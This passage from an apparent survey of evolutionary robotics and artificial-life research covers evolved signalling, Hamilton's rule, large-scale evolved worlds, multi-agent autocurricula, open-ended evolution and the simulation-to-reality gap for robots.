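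Mitri attributes the 4.7% loss to the 2.3% of robots with the most extreme responses to blue light, which scored 0.01 on average, while the best responders scored 0.29. Those robots can explain only about half of the loss, because the average falls by a little over 2% when 2.3% of a population scores almost nothing. The other robots must have lost something too, perhaps by making a few useless trips towards lights.

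"Concealment" therefore describes the evolved behaviour better. A robot that turns off its light at the food and flashes elsewhere does mislead others in effect, because their ancestors evolved to approach blue light when it usually meant food. But selection clearly favoured staying dark at the food, while much of the flashing elsewhere was left over from the first generation's random behaviour. The section on safety covers whether more capable agents could evolve worse forms of this.

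### When it pays to help a rival

Signalling near food helps others but puts the signaller at a disadvantage. Floreano and Keller review an experiment that shows this kind of trade-off more clearly. Ten small robots pushed tokens towards a white wall. A small token gave one point to the robot that pushed it. A large token needed at least two robots to push it, but gave one point to every robot in the group. Either token gave a robot that pushed it one point, and the small one was easier to push. Unrelated robots pushed only small tokens, even though a large one was worth ten times as much to the group, while clones mostly pushed large ones.

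The biologist William Hamilton worked out the general condition in 1964. A behaviour that costs an individual $c$ offspring and gives others $b$ offspring should spread when

$$r\,b > c$$

where $r$ is the relatedness between the helper and those it helps. In groups made up partly of clones, $r$ is roughly the chance that another member of the group has the same genome as the helper.

For example, suppose eight robots forage together. A robot that finds an item can keep it for 1 point, or share it, in which case the other seven split 4 points equally. So $c$ is 1 and $b$ is 4. If six of the eight are clones and the other two are unrelated to everyone, the chance that two robots picked at random have the same genome is

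$$\frac{6}{8} \times \frac{5}{7} \approx 0.54$$

On average, about 2.1 of the 4 points go to copies of the sharer's genome. That is more than the 1 point the sharer gave up, so sharing spreads. If the group has three clones of one kind, three of another and two of a third, $r$ is 0.25 and an average of 1 point goes to copies of the sharer, so selection favours neither option. If all eight are unrelated, none of the points go to copies of the sharer, and sharing dies out.

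*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) simulated groups of eight robots that pushed food items to a wall. One output of each robot's neural network determined whether it kept or shared the reward. The study combined five levels of relatedness ($r$) with five ratios of cost to benefit ($c/b$), and evolved 20 populations for each of the 25 combinations. By the end, robots shared nearly everything when $r$ was greater than $c/b$ and almost nothing when it was smaller. When the two were equal, sharing stayed around its starting level of 50%, with large differences between populations, as expected from chance alone.

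Hamilton's original derivation assumed that genes have small, independent effects, but the genes in these robots often had large effects that depended on other genes. In each of the two treatments that Waibel and colleagues examined, over 40% of single medium-sized mutations changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter, and in nearly 60% of cases the effect of one mutation depended on another gene. Hamilton's rule still predicted the outcome every time.

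The test was also easier because the designers set the rewards, and a shared item was worth the same however many other robots shared. In nature, the benefit of an action often depends on what others do. This is also true in the blue-light experiments, where a flash near food is useful only if others are attracted to blue. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) argues that the simple formula need not be used in all such cases, because an accurate rule may need more terms. In the University of Amsterdam's *The science of sacrifice* (2025), van Veelen describes this as a way to settle a long dispute about whether the rule always holds.

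Part of that dispute is about definitions. Van Veelen (2018) points out in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* that one common method calculates $b$ and $c$ by fitting a regression to the data, which means no data could violate the rule. Waibel and colleagues fixed the rewards before evolution began, so their populations could have violated it. Their result is good evidence for the simple rule when benefits add up, but it doesn't show whether the rule holds when they don't.

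Mitri's thesis also tested how relatedness affects signals, using five levels of relatedness and individual selection. As relatedness rose, robots flashed more near food and less near poison and elsewhere, so the light became a more reliable guide and scores went up. When the robots could not see blue light, relatedness made no significant difference to their scores, which suggests the gain came from communication. The total amount of flashing did not change significantly with relatedness, so counting flashes alone would not have revealed the difference between helpful and unhelpful robots.

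Animals can also help non-relatives, expecting help in return. None of these robots could do that, because they could not remember who had helped them. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016) also began with robots that had no memory, but they foraged in pairs. Clones often helped each other in all ten simulations, while unrelated robots helped less often than they would have by accident, so they were actively avoiding helping.

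### Signals about mushrooms

Hamilton's rule covers signals that reduce the sender's fitness. If informing others neither helps nor harms the sender, selection on the sender does not favor useful signals, and it is less obvious why they would evolve. Cangelosi and Parisi (1998) studied this problem in *The emergence of a "language" in an evolving population of neural networks*, using networks that had to approach edible mushrooms and avoid poisonous ones. The networks could also produce signals, which others could use to decide whether to approach a mushroom.

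Useful signals evolved even though agents were not directly selected for producing them. Cangelosi and Parisi explain the signals as a by-product of learning to tell the mushrooms apart, an ability that evolves because it helps the individual that has it.

A very small network shows how this could work. Suppose a hidden unit $h$ has evolved to be 1 for edible mushrooms and 0 for poisonous ones, because the agent needs it to steer. The same unit also connects to a signal output, with a random weight of 0.8 and a constant of −0.3:

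$$s = 0.8\,h - 0.3$$

The agent then produces a signal of 0.5 at edible mushrooms and −0.3 at poisonous ones. Almost any other weight would also give two different signals. Nothing has selected for the difference, but listeners can now evolve to approach in response to one signal and stay away in response to the other.

This signaling could break down in two ways. First, if agents have different random weights, a signal that means "edible" from one may mean "poisonous" from another, so listeners need senders that share a code, for instance by inheriting it from a common ancestor. Second, informing others could begin to harm the sender. The blue light in the Lausanne arena also began as a by-product, and selection suppressed it once it drew crowds.

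Relatedness might help with both problems. Mitri describes a later simulation by Marco Mirolli and Parisi in which agents again signalled about edible and poisonous objects. The signals improved as the chance of communicating with a sibling increased, but Mitri notes that the study included no statistical analysis, so the result is only suggestive.

### When other agents are worth watching

An agent can also use information that others have no control over. In *Environmental requirements for the use of social information by artificial life agents*, Charterton, Borg and Ekárt (2026) gave each agent a beacon that showed its energy. An agent started with 100 units, gained 50 from food and lost 50 from poison. Staying alive used 0.1 units per step, and moving used another 0.1. A generation lasted 1,000 steps, so an agent that did nothing would run out of energy at the end.

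Evolution set both the structure and the weights of the agents' networks, and the agents did not learn during their lives. Some agents received the position of the nearest item, with or without a sign of whether it was food or poison. Others received only the position and brightness of the strongest beacon, and a third group received both. In some versions, agents could also sense their own energy. Charterton and colleagues ran 20,000 simulations with different numbers of agents and items, and counted how often each kind of agent reached a target score.

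Social information never helped the agents. Those that sensed only items did best, and agents succeeded less often when the beacon was added. Agents that sensed only the beacon almost never reached the target, and none reached it in 50 further runs of 1,000 generations each.

Even knowing which items were poisonous brought no advantage in the overall count. The most successful agents sensed only the position of the nearest item. About a tenth of the successful runs with item information reached the target in the first generation, before any evolution, using a network that connected the position directly to movement. When there are two food items for every poisonous one, an agent that eats everything gains about 17 units per item on average, so avoiding poison isn't essential. Charterton and colleagues concluded that the world was too simple for agents to need social information.

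The layout of the world suggests two more specific reasons. First, an agent nearly always had something in view. It could see items up to 250 pixels away in an arena of 800 by 600, so from the centre it could see about 40% of the arena. That area would initially contain roughly 16 to 25 items. Second, items disappeared when an agent ate them, so a bright beacon showed that there had been food along that agent's path and that at least some of it was gone.

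The Lausanne arena was different in both respects. The food never ran out, so a robot standing beside it was a good sign that food was still there. Every robot could see two red lights but couldn't tell which one was food, and a feeding robot's position showed which it was. Other agents are probably worth watching when they reveal something that an agent's own sensors miss and the food lasts long enough for latecomers to get some.

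The beacons in Charterton and colleagues' world were always accurate. The researchers propose letting agents adjust their own beacons in future experiments. If that world also had lasting food that agents crowded around, the Lausanne results suggest that unrelated agents would evolve to keep their beacons dim when well fed.

In *Emergence of Internal State-Modulated Swarming in Multi-Agent Patch Foraging System*, Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven (2026) used food patches that stayed in place and grew back. Their 300 foragers could see only a limited distance ahead, and other agents could block their view. All the foragers on a patch split its food equally, so each got less when others joined. Fitness was the amount of food an agent had stored at the end, with no reward for staying near others.

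The researchers then took ten evolved foragers and removed all the food. The foragers gathered, with an average distance to the nearest neighbour of about 17 units. When the researchers switched off the foragers' ability to sense one another, the distance stayed around 36. Presumably the foragers had evolved to treat a neighbour as a sign of food, and they kept doing so when there was none.

They gathered more closely when they had less food stored. Two of the network's 40 hidden units tracked the size of the store, which allowed a test like those on command neurons. Chaturvedi and colleagues placed one forager 50 units from another that could not move, and fixed the two hidden units at the values they would have if its store were nearly empty:

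| Forager's actual store | Steps to reach the other, units free | Steps to reach the other, units fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,411 | 86 |
| 25 | 3,192 | 507 |
| 30 | 8,476 | 627 |
| 35 | Not within 10,000 | 709 |

The two units therefore help to control when a forager approaches others, at least in the network Chaturvedi and colleagues tested. The size of the effect varied between training runs. They relate the effect to a theory from animal behaviour, in which well-fed animals protect what they have while hungry ones take more risks, including the risk of having to share. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that approaching others brought the foragers more food. One could test this by evolving a second population that can't sense other agents and comparing how much food each population collects.

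## Do larger worlds produce more complex behaviour?

The foragers in the last experiment shared their world with about 300 others, which is a lot by the standards of this research. Still, agents may stay simple because they have too little room or too few rivals. Bejjani and colleagues tested this in worlds of up to a million cells, with more than 60,000 agents alive at once. Language models gain new abilities as they get larger, and the researchers wanted to know whether a whole ecosystem would too.

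As described earlier, these agents have no memory and no reward, and their networks change only by mutation from parent to child.

### Food that piles up inland

The main experiment takes place in a beach world, which is part sea and part dry land. Besides water and energy, agents need biomass, the material their bodies are made of. A parent must collect enough spare biomass to make a child. The total amount of biomass never changes. When an agent dies, everything it was carrying drops into the cell where it stood.

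Under this rule, deaths on the beach can wipe out the whole population. Early agents can't navigate, so some wander out of the sea, fail to find their way back and die. Each death moves a little biomass from the sea to the land, where other agents can't safely reach it. In one run in a world 256 cells wide, this nearly doubled the uneaten biomass on land within 50,000 steps. The agents in the water no longer had enough material to reproduce, and the last one died after about 185,000 steps.

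Other populations had a compass, a sensor that shows which of four directions the agent is facing. One of these began the same way, but after about 150,000 steps some agents started walking inland to eat and then returning to the water. By step 200,000 they had cleared the beach, and the population survived until the run ended at two million steps. Bejjani and colleagues call this "mining", and count it as having appeared when the biomass on land drops at least 10% below its peak.

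A round trip seems to require memory, but an agent can use its own water store instead. Suppose the sea is to the west and $w$ is the store, from 0 for empty to 1 for full. The agent could score the two directions like this:

$$s_{\text{west}} = 0.5 - w, \qquad s_{\text{east}} = w - 0.5$$

If the agent also drinks its fill whenever it stands in water, it will walk inland with a full store and turn back when half of it is gone. The evolved rule may be different, but results from other landscapes suggest it is about as simple. On an island or an isthmus, walking straight east or west always leads to water, and agents with a compass learned to mine in all eight runs. Around a lake or along a channel, no such rule works, and the agents learned to mine in five of eight runs.

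### What a bigger beach changed

Bejjani and colleagues ran the beach world at each of five sizes, four times with a compass and four times without. The starting population was proportional to the area, from 128 agents in the smallest world to 32,768 in the largest.

| Width in cells | With compass: runs with mining | With compass: runs that died out | Without compass: runs with mining | Without compass: runs that died out |
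|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 512 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 1,024 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Populations in three of the largest worlds without a compass survived for two million steps without ever mining, so size can keep a population alive even if it learns nothing new. Geometry may be part of the reason. The biomass in the sea grows with the sea's area, while agents leave the water only along the shore, which grows with the world's width, so a sea in a world twice as wide should take about twice as long to lose its biomass. Without a compass, populations lasted 66,000 steps on average at a width of 128 and 146,000 at 256, which fits that estimate. At 512 they lasted 845,000, much longer than geometry alone would predict.

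Four runs per setting is very few, so the researchers also analysed a larger set of 192 runs at widths of 128 and 512. They fitted a standard model from medical statistics, in which the chance that an event happens at time $t$, if it hasn't happened yet, is

$$h(t) = h_0(t)\; a^{L}\, b^{C}$$

Here $L$ is 1 for the larger world and 0 for the smaller, $C$ is 1 with a compass and 0 without, and $h_0(t)$ is the rate in small worlds without a compass. For extinction, $a$ was 0.04, so populations in the larger world died out at about a twenty-fifth of the rate in the smaller one. For mining, $a$ was 6.07 (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 10.2), so mining appeared sooner in the larger world. This contradicts one sentence in the paper's main text, which says mining appeared sooner in smaller worlds. The compass had a larger effect on mining than the sixteenfold increase in area, with $b$ at 34.59,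 though the interval runs from 13.5 to 88.6.

A rate of 6.07 could mean that mining starts earlier in large worlds or just that it starts in more of them. In the table's runs with a compass, mining began after about 58,000 steps on average in worlds of size 128 and 512, counting only runs where it appeared. That suggests the second explanation, although populations in small worlds that were slow to discover mining may have died out first.

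Bejjani and colleagues tested whether large worlds look more reliable only because they contain more agents, which averages out noise. They compared 4 worlds of width 512, 16 of width 256 and 64 of width 128, so each set had the same total area and the same number of starting agents. If size only averaged out noise, mining should have been equally common in all three sets. When agents had a compass, mining appeared in all 4 of the largest worlds and 15 of the 16 medium ones, but was unreliable in the smallest, where many populations died out.

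This rules out mere averaging, but a large world could still behave like a bundle of lottery tickets. A world of width 512 has the area of sixteen worlds of width 128. Even if each of those sixteen areas had only a one in four chance of discovering mining, the chance that at least one would do so is

$$1 - 0.75^{16} \approx 0.99$$

In one large world, successful agents could spread into areas where others had died out, which separate worlds don't allow. Bejjani and colleagues similarly suggest that a larger population helps because it produces more mutations and is less likely to die out by bad luck. Walsman, who led the project, also says in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) that a larger population is "less likely to get wiped out by something pathological early on".

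Other tests support this explanation. At a width of 256, starting with 128 agents worked as well as starting with 8,192, because within 50,000 steps every population had moved towards the number that the food could support. Starting with biomass in half the cells instead of a sixteenth, without changing the area, raised the average peak population from 1,608 to 5,353 and made mining more consistent and extinction rarer. The choice of network also mattered less in larger worlds. At a width of 256, agents with the shallowest networks died out in every run and those with the deepest died out in half of them, but at 512 both kinds mined in every run.

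### What sight was worth

In a second set of experiments, the whole world was ocean and agents could attack each other. Some agents could see nearby cells, while others sensed only their compass direction and the resources in their own cell. An attack killed every agent in a three-by-three square in front of the attacker, which could then eat its victims' resources.

Agents with vision moved less, ate more and attacked rarely, on about 1.5% of their steps in the larger worlds. They made about 0.75 kills per attack, which Bejjani and colleagues describe as a kill rate of roughly 75%. The researchers also conclude that vision offers a growing advantage as worlds get larger. Dividing their average populations by the area shows where that advantage comes from:

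| Width in cells | Agents per 1,000 cells, with vision | Agents per 1,000 cells, without | Kills per attack, with vision | Kills per attack, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 67 | 52 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 256 | 64 | 38 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 512 | 62 | 28 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 1,024 | 60 | 22 | 0.73 | 0.24 |

Agents with vision did about equally well in worlds of every size, but blind agents did worse in large worlds, so the gap between them widened. Blind agents may have done worse because they often gathered in the corners, which make up a smaller share of a larger world. Crowding might also explain their high kill rates in small worlds, since an attack into a crowd hits another agent even without aim.

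Larger worlds therefore made useful behaviour more reliable and populations more stable, but the evidence that they produced new kinds of behaviour is much weaker. Bejjani and colleagues write that some behaviours appear only in sufficiently large worlds, but mining with a compass and accurate attacks both appeared at a width of 128 or less. The best candidate for such a behaviour seems to be mining without a compass, which appeared only at a width of 1,024 in the main experiment. However, it also appeared once at a width of 256, in the test that varied the starting population.

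### Other crowded worlds

Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023), in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of non-episodic neuroevolution in large multi-agent environments*, evolved thousands of agents in a world of about 100,000 cells. Food grew back faster where other food was nearby, so agents that ate everything in an area had less to eat there later. Three of the five runs collapsed, even though the researchers had adjusted the settings to prevent this. In one of the other runs, some agents travelled in straight lines and ate whatever they came across, while others stayed near a patch of food and let it regrow.

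Hamon and colleagues then tested 50 of these agents, each alone in a small arena. Nine ate less readily when food was plentiful than when it was scarce. These agents have a memory, so this restraint could depend on what an agent has recently seen, though the researchers did not settle that question. When the agents could reproduce and had to compete with their offspring, the groups ate more at first and then slowed down again.

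*Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019) used reinforcement learning instead of inheritance. Up to 128 agents searched for food and water, fought each other and received a reward of 1 for every step they stayed alive. When the researchers mixed agents from different experiments, those trained in larger populations always lived longer. But the larger populations also had more separately trained policies, one for every 16 agents, so either the extra agents or the extra policies could have helped. In further tests on a single map, larger populations explored more widely, and groups with different policies settled in different areas. When the maps varied, even small populations explored well.

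Suarez and colleagues call competition "a curriculum magnifier, not a curriculum in and of itself", because rivals can only make agents better at things the world already allows. In *JaxLife*, Lu, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tried to make a world that allows almost anything. Agents can program its robots by sending them messages, and the researchers proved that enough of these robots could together carry out any computation. They also programmed some of the robots by hand to patrol, carry agents around and relay information.

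Evolution used far less of this potential. In a run with 128 agents, robots and agents moved along diagonal stripes and made the ground there produce more food, until the pattern broke down and energy use fell. Large patterns like this appeared only with enough agents. With 256, however, the land tended to become less fertile as the agents exhausted their main food source, and messages had almost no influence on what agents did. Lu and colleagues report that results varied greatly with the starting conditions.

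| World | Most agents at once | What a newborn gets | What emerged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bejjani and colleagues | Over 60,000 | Parent's weights, mutated | Mining, foraging by sight, attacks |
| Hamon and colleagues | Thousands | Parent's weights, mutated | Travellers and patient foragers |
| Lu and colleagues | 256 | Parent's weights, mutated | Simple farming with robots, some use of messages |
| Suarez and colleagues | 128 | A shared policy, trained by reward | Exploration, fighting, separate territories |

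The world with the most agents did not produce the most complex behaviour in this table. The worlds differ in too many ways for a fair test, but the available actions and objects seem to matter at least as much as the number of agents.

### When designers set the task

The most elaborate behaviour learned from scratch has come from agents with a task. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019) trained two small teams of agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. Hiders scored 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and seekers scored the opposite. Neither team was rewarded directly for using the boxes or ramps.

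After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and 10 million games later the hiders learned to lock the ramps away first. The researchers expected no further strategies, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers began climbing from a locked ramp onto a box and riding it to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built.

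Scale also mattered here, measured as the amount of experience used in each update of the networks. At the standard setting, the agents took 132 million games to reach the stage where hiders lock the ramps away. With a quarter as much experience per update, they never reached that stage.

The hide-and-seek agents' skills did not transfer well to other tasks. On three of five tests with the same kinds of objects, these agents did slightly better than agents trained from scratch or by rewarding exploration. On another, which was to build a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than agents trained from scratch, despite having spent hundreds of millions of games hiding in shelters.

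DeepMind tried to train agents with broader skills by generating the tasks automatically. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes XLand, a vast collection of 3D worlds and multiplayer games. Agents learned by reinforcement learning, and each generation learned from the previous generation's best agent. The final agents rarely failed completely at games they had never played, unless the games were impossible for humans. AdA, the agent in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), could improve at a new task over a few attempts. On 30 unfamiliar tasks written by hand, its median score rose with practice about as quickly as human players' did.

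None of the survival worlds has produced agents as versatile as XLand's. But its designers supplied the reward and the rules that generate all its tasks, and Lu and colleagues point out that much of the interesting variety is in these tasks and worlds rather than in the agents.

By 2026, some of this work had moved to agents already trained on human data. In *AgentGarten*, such agents replayed hide-and-seek, building shelters by round 4 and using ramps to cross by round 10. Agents that started from scratch took tens of millions of games. *TerraLingua* (2026) puts language-model agents in a world where they must eat and can die. Because these agents already have ideas about shelters and food, how quickly they develop such behaviours shows little about what a world can teach a network that starts with random weights.

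Most worlds for agents that learn without human data are still small. The one in *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) has 10,000 cells and discourages crowding by raising the energy agents need to stay alive. Each agent needs about 86 times as much when 2,000 are alive as when fewer than 800 are. In *Microcosmos*, Tensen, Regan and colleagues (2026) note that most simulators with realistic physics can't support populations as large as long-running evolution requires. They built a faster simulator, in which flexible chains swim through a fluid.

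### Why does complexity stall?

*Open-ended evolution* is evolution that keeps generating new forms and behaviours, as life on Earth has. Simulations have struggled to match this. One promising early example was Tierra, a world of self-copying computer programs from the early 1990s, where parasites evolved, and then parasites of those parasites (*Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, 2026). But many simulated populations improve for a while and then level off.

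Larger worlds don't seem to keep producing new behaviour. *Evolutionary foraging in grids* (2026) evolved search patterns on grids 211, 503 and 1,009 cells wide. At every size, agents evolved the same kind of search pattern, and fitness rose during the early generations and then fluctuated around a plateau. In one of Bejjani's largest beach worlds, agents cleared the land, food built up again at the ends of the beach, and groups of agents evolved mining a second time.

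Progress can stall because survival is too easy. Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, put evolving agents into Atari games and replaced the score with life and death. In their version of Pong, an agent dies when the ball gets past its paddle. The agents first evolved to return the ball in fairly predictable ways. Later they found a spot where the paddle could stay still and the rally would go on forever, because the computer opponent always hit the ball back to exactly that place.

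Agents behaved similarly in other games. In Space Invaders, destroying the last alien ends the game and the agent's life, so agents shot all but one alien and dodged its fire. In a version of boxing where a single punch was fatal, they stood in a corner and kept punching, which made the opponent walk into the punches and back off. A robot arm that had to touch targets to gain energy learned to fold and extend while spinning so fast that it swept across every possible target position. When Schmidgall and Hays made movement use energy, the arm started reaching for targets slowly and precisely.

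These tricks solve the agents' problem well, so a designer who wants different behaviour has to change the problem. They can also stop evolution. Schmidgall and Hays's agents lived in a row of cells and could reproduce only into an empty neighbouring cell. Once every cell holds an agent that never dies, no more agents can be born. Bejjani and colleagues' world avoids this because its agents grow old and die, which frees biomass for new ones.

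Competition is supposed to keep agents from stalling, since each improvement by one side gives the other a new problem. This worked for a while in hide-and-seek, but Baker and colleagues expected no new strategies beyond the six stages they had observed, because the game offers a limited number of useful things to do. One of the most impressive stages, riding on boxes, came from a flaw in the physics, much like the trick in Pong. Agents could ride boxes only because the simulator let them push themselves along without touching the ground.

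An arms race can also end on only one side. Yamada, Shawe-Taylor and Fountas (2020), in *Evolution of a Complex Predator-Prey Ecosystem*, started a world with 1,000 predators and 1,000 prey of each of three kinds: those that acted randomly, those that had stopped learning, and those that were still learning. Prey that were still learning replaced the other prey, but predators that were still learning did no better than those that had stopped, which suggests that they had nothing left to learn in that world.

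To find out whether evolution has really stalled, researchers need a way to measure novelty. Mark Bedau and colleagues proposed a well-known test in 1998. In a simple version, each gene variant $i$ builds up activity for as long as it exists,

$$a_i(t) = \sum_{s \le t} p_i(s)$$

where $p_i(s)$ is 1 if some agent carries the variant at step $s$ and 0 otherwise. A variant can also last a long time by luck. The test therefore uses a second "shadow" population with births and deaths at the same times, but with parents and victims chosen at random. Variants that last much longer than those in the shadow population are probably useful. If new variants of this kind keep appearing, and the total activity keeps growing, evolution counts as open-ended.

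Lu and colleagues name Geb, a 1990s world of competing agents, as the first simulation said to pass the test, though they call it relatively simple. A simple world can pass because the test measures how often something new succeeds, not how complex it is. Suppose prey carry a 20-bit colour code and predators learn to recognise the most common code. Prey with a rare code survive and multiply until predators learn their code too. There are about a million codes, so new ones could keep succeeding for a very long time without any agent learning to do anything new.

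Newer measures often use neural networks to estimate how much a simulation's states differ. *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (2026) acknowledges that these measures work well but criticises them as black boxes, and proposes one based on how structure differs between fine and coarse scales. Other researchers are trying to find out what keeps evolution going. *Genesis* (2026) is a platform for testing evolution without a fitness function, and *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (2026) uses it to simulate 512 agents on a grid 128 cells wide.

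Bejjani and colleagues varied the size of a world with few things to do. Lu and colleagues built a world that offered many things to do, but they kept it small. A natural next experiment would be to enlarge a rich world without changing its rules and check whether agents start using parts of it they had ignored. Walsman's team is working on spreading its worlds across several processors, which would allow even larger populations. But John reports that Walsman doesn't know whether evolving something like an octopus would take an enormous world or a fairly small, better-designed one.

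## Does the behaviour carry over to physical robots?

Every world in the previous section was a simulation, and agents can learn things in a simulation that don't hold in the physical world. The hide-and-seek agents, for example, rode on boxes because of a flaw in the simulated physics. Behaviour developed in simulation can therefore work less well on a physical robot, a loss that roboticists call the *reality gap*.

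In the early 1990s the roboticist Rodney Brooks called it "a near certainty" that programs which worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones. Real sensors return slightly different readings each time, even from the same wall, and real wheels never turn at exactly the speed they should. Contact with the ground is harder still to simulate. A foot grips the floor as long as

$$F_{\text{side}} \le \mu F_{\text{down}}$$

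where $F_{\text{side}}$ is the sideways push, $F_{\text{down}}$ the load on the foot and $\mu$ the friction between foot and floor. Suppose $\mu$ is 0.6 in the simulator and 0.5 on the laboratory floor. A robot that pushes sideways with 0.55 times the load walks in simulation and slips in the laboratory.

Evolution and reinforcement learning tend to find such errors because both keep whatever scores best. If faster walkers score higher, the winners will push about as hard as the simulated floor allows, and a small error in $\mu$ matters most at that limit.

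### Adding noise to the simulator

An early remedy was to make the simulated sensors and motors as unreliable as the real ones. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, tested how much noise works best. They built a simulator of the Khepera, a round two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across, from measurements of a real one. Roughly speaking, each simulated sensor reading was

$$x = f(s) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0,\ (k\sigma)^2\big)$$

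where $f(s)$ is the reading the model predicts in situation $s$, and $\sigma$ is the spread they had measured on the real robot. They set $k$ to 0, 1 or 2, for no noise, realistic noise or double noise. For each setting they evolved five populations to avoid obstacles and five to approach a lamp, then loaded the evolved networks onto the real robot. They marked each one out of 10 for how well it behaved in simulation and how closely the real robot matched that behaviour:

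| Simulated noise | Avoiding obstacles: quality | Avoiding obstacles: match | Approaching a lamp: quality | Approaching a lamp: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Realistic | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

One robot that evolved in simulation without noise circled its arena by turning exactly ninety degrees at each wall. Its network did not use the sensors on one side, which did no harm as long as every turn was exact. The real robot turned imprecisely, so it drifted off course and hit things on the side it could not sense.

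Too much noise in the simulation caused a different failure. One lamp-seeking robot had a sensor on each side that drove the opposite wheel. When it faced the lamp directly, both sensor readings were just below the threshold needed to drive the wheels. In simulation, the doubled noise regularly pushed both readings above the threshold, so the robot moved forward. The real sensors were less noisy, so the real robot mostly jittered from side to side.

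The experimenters scored their own robots subjectively, and five runs per setting is very few. But the two failures are convincing regardless of the averages, because the researchers could trace each one to a specific feature of the simulator.

The kind of noise matters as well as the amount. Meeden, in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, found that some groups of sensors go wrong together, whereas simulators usually gave each sensor its own independent noise. If a controller averages $n$ sensors whose errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of the average has a standard deviation of

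$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

Averaging eight sensors with independent errors reduces the error to 35% of a single sensor's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 75%. A controller that evolved to rely on the average in a simulator with independent errors would therefore get a much less steady signal on a real robot with correlated ones. When Meeden added noise shared across sensors to the simulator, evolved behaviour transferred better.

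### Varying the simulator from trial to trial

The jittering robot had come to depend on noise because the noise was always there. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, proposed changing the simulator itself between trials:

1. List the interactions between robot and surroundings that the behaviour needs, and model them roughly.
2. At the start of each trial, alter these by a random amount, about as much as the model might be wrong.
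3. Alter everything else in the simulator so much that no controller can rely on it.
4. Select the controllers that do well in trial after trial.

If $\phi$ stands for all the simulator's settings and $F$ for the score, evolution is now looking for the weights $\theta$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[F(\theta, \phi)\big]$$

instead of the score in one particular simulator.

For example, suppose food lies 50 cm ahead and a robot can eat it from up to 5 cm away. One controller drives for five seconds and stops, while another drives until its food sensor switches on. Both get a perfect score in a simulator where the robot moves at 10 cm per second. On a real robot that moves at 8 cm per second, the first stops 10 cm short of the food. If the simulator instead picks the speed uniformly at random between 7 and 13 cm per second, the first controller succeeds only at speeds between 9 and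 11, or a third of the time, while the second succeeds every time and takes over the population.

Jakobi tried the method on a memory task. A Khepera robot drove down a corridor, passed a lamp on one side, and had to turn towards that side at a T-junction. The simulator, about 300 lines of code, represented the junction with two separate straight corridors. When the robot reached the end of the first, the program moved it into the middle of the second, facing the wall. This left a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze has an opening, so the program varied the sensor readings from that stretch of wall between trials. Controllers had to ignore those readings to score well reliably. The program also varied the corridor width from 13 to 23 cm. Jakobi reports that the evolved controllers were extremely robust in the real maze.

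Evolution can handle only so much variation. If the simulator is so crude that step 3 covers nearly everything, evolution won't produce a controller that works reliably, so there will be nothing to transfer to a physical robot.

### Continuing on the robot

Another option is to continue evolving the controllers on the physical robot. Jakobi and colleagues describe Khepera controllers by Nolfi, Miglino and Parisi that transferred badly from simulation but worked well after a few more generations on the real robot.

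Training entirely on physical robots is slow. The looping-maze robots described earlier needed 100 generations of 39 minutes each, or 65 hours, to learn to drive without hitting walls. Batteries also run down, parts break, and something has to put the robot back at the start of each trial.

Some researchers avoid separate trials by letting robots evolve while they operate. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* describes the usual procedure, in which each robot runs its own copy of the algorithm. When two robots meet, they exchange genomes. When a robot's time or virtual energy runs out, it combines and mutates genomes it has collected and switches to the resulting controller. No outside computer ranks the robots. This is closer to natural selection than most of the Lausanne laboratory's experiments were, but it still has to run in real time on physical robots.

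### What has worked on real robots

The Lausanne robots evolved their blue-light signalling in simulation. Floreano and colleagues then loaded evolved genomes onto physical robots and report that these robots behaved the same way, but they give no measurements of how closely the behaviour matched.

Floreano and Keller review several other successes. The robots that returned to a black patch to recharge evolved entirely on hardware, although their battery was simulated. A video shows one reaching the patch about two seconds before its charge runs out. In another experiment, predator robots with cameras chased prey that were twice as fast but could sense a predator only within half a centimetre. Ten pairs of populations evolved for 100 generations in simulation, and three pairs evolved for 25 generations on real robots. In both cases, the predators and prey cycled through a series of strategies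 for chasing and escaping.

Robot bodies evolved in simulation have also been physically built. Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack evolved simulated machines made of bars, joints and motors that change a bar's length, and scored them by how far they moved. After 300 generations they 3D-printed the best ones, and Floreano and Keller describe one of these as able to move fast.

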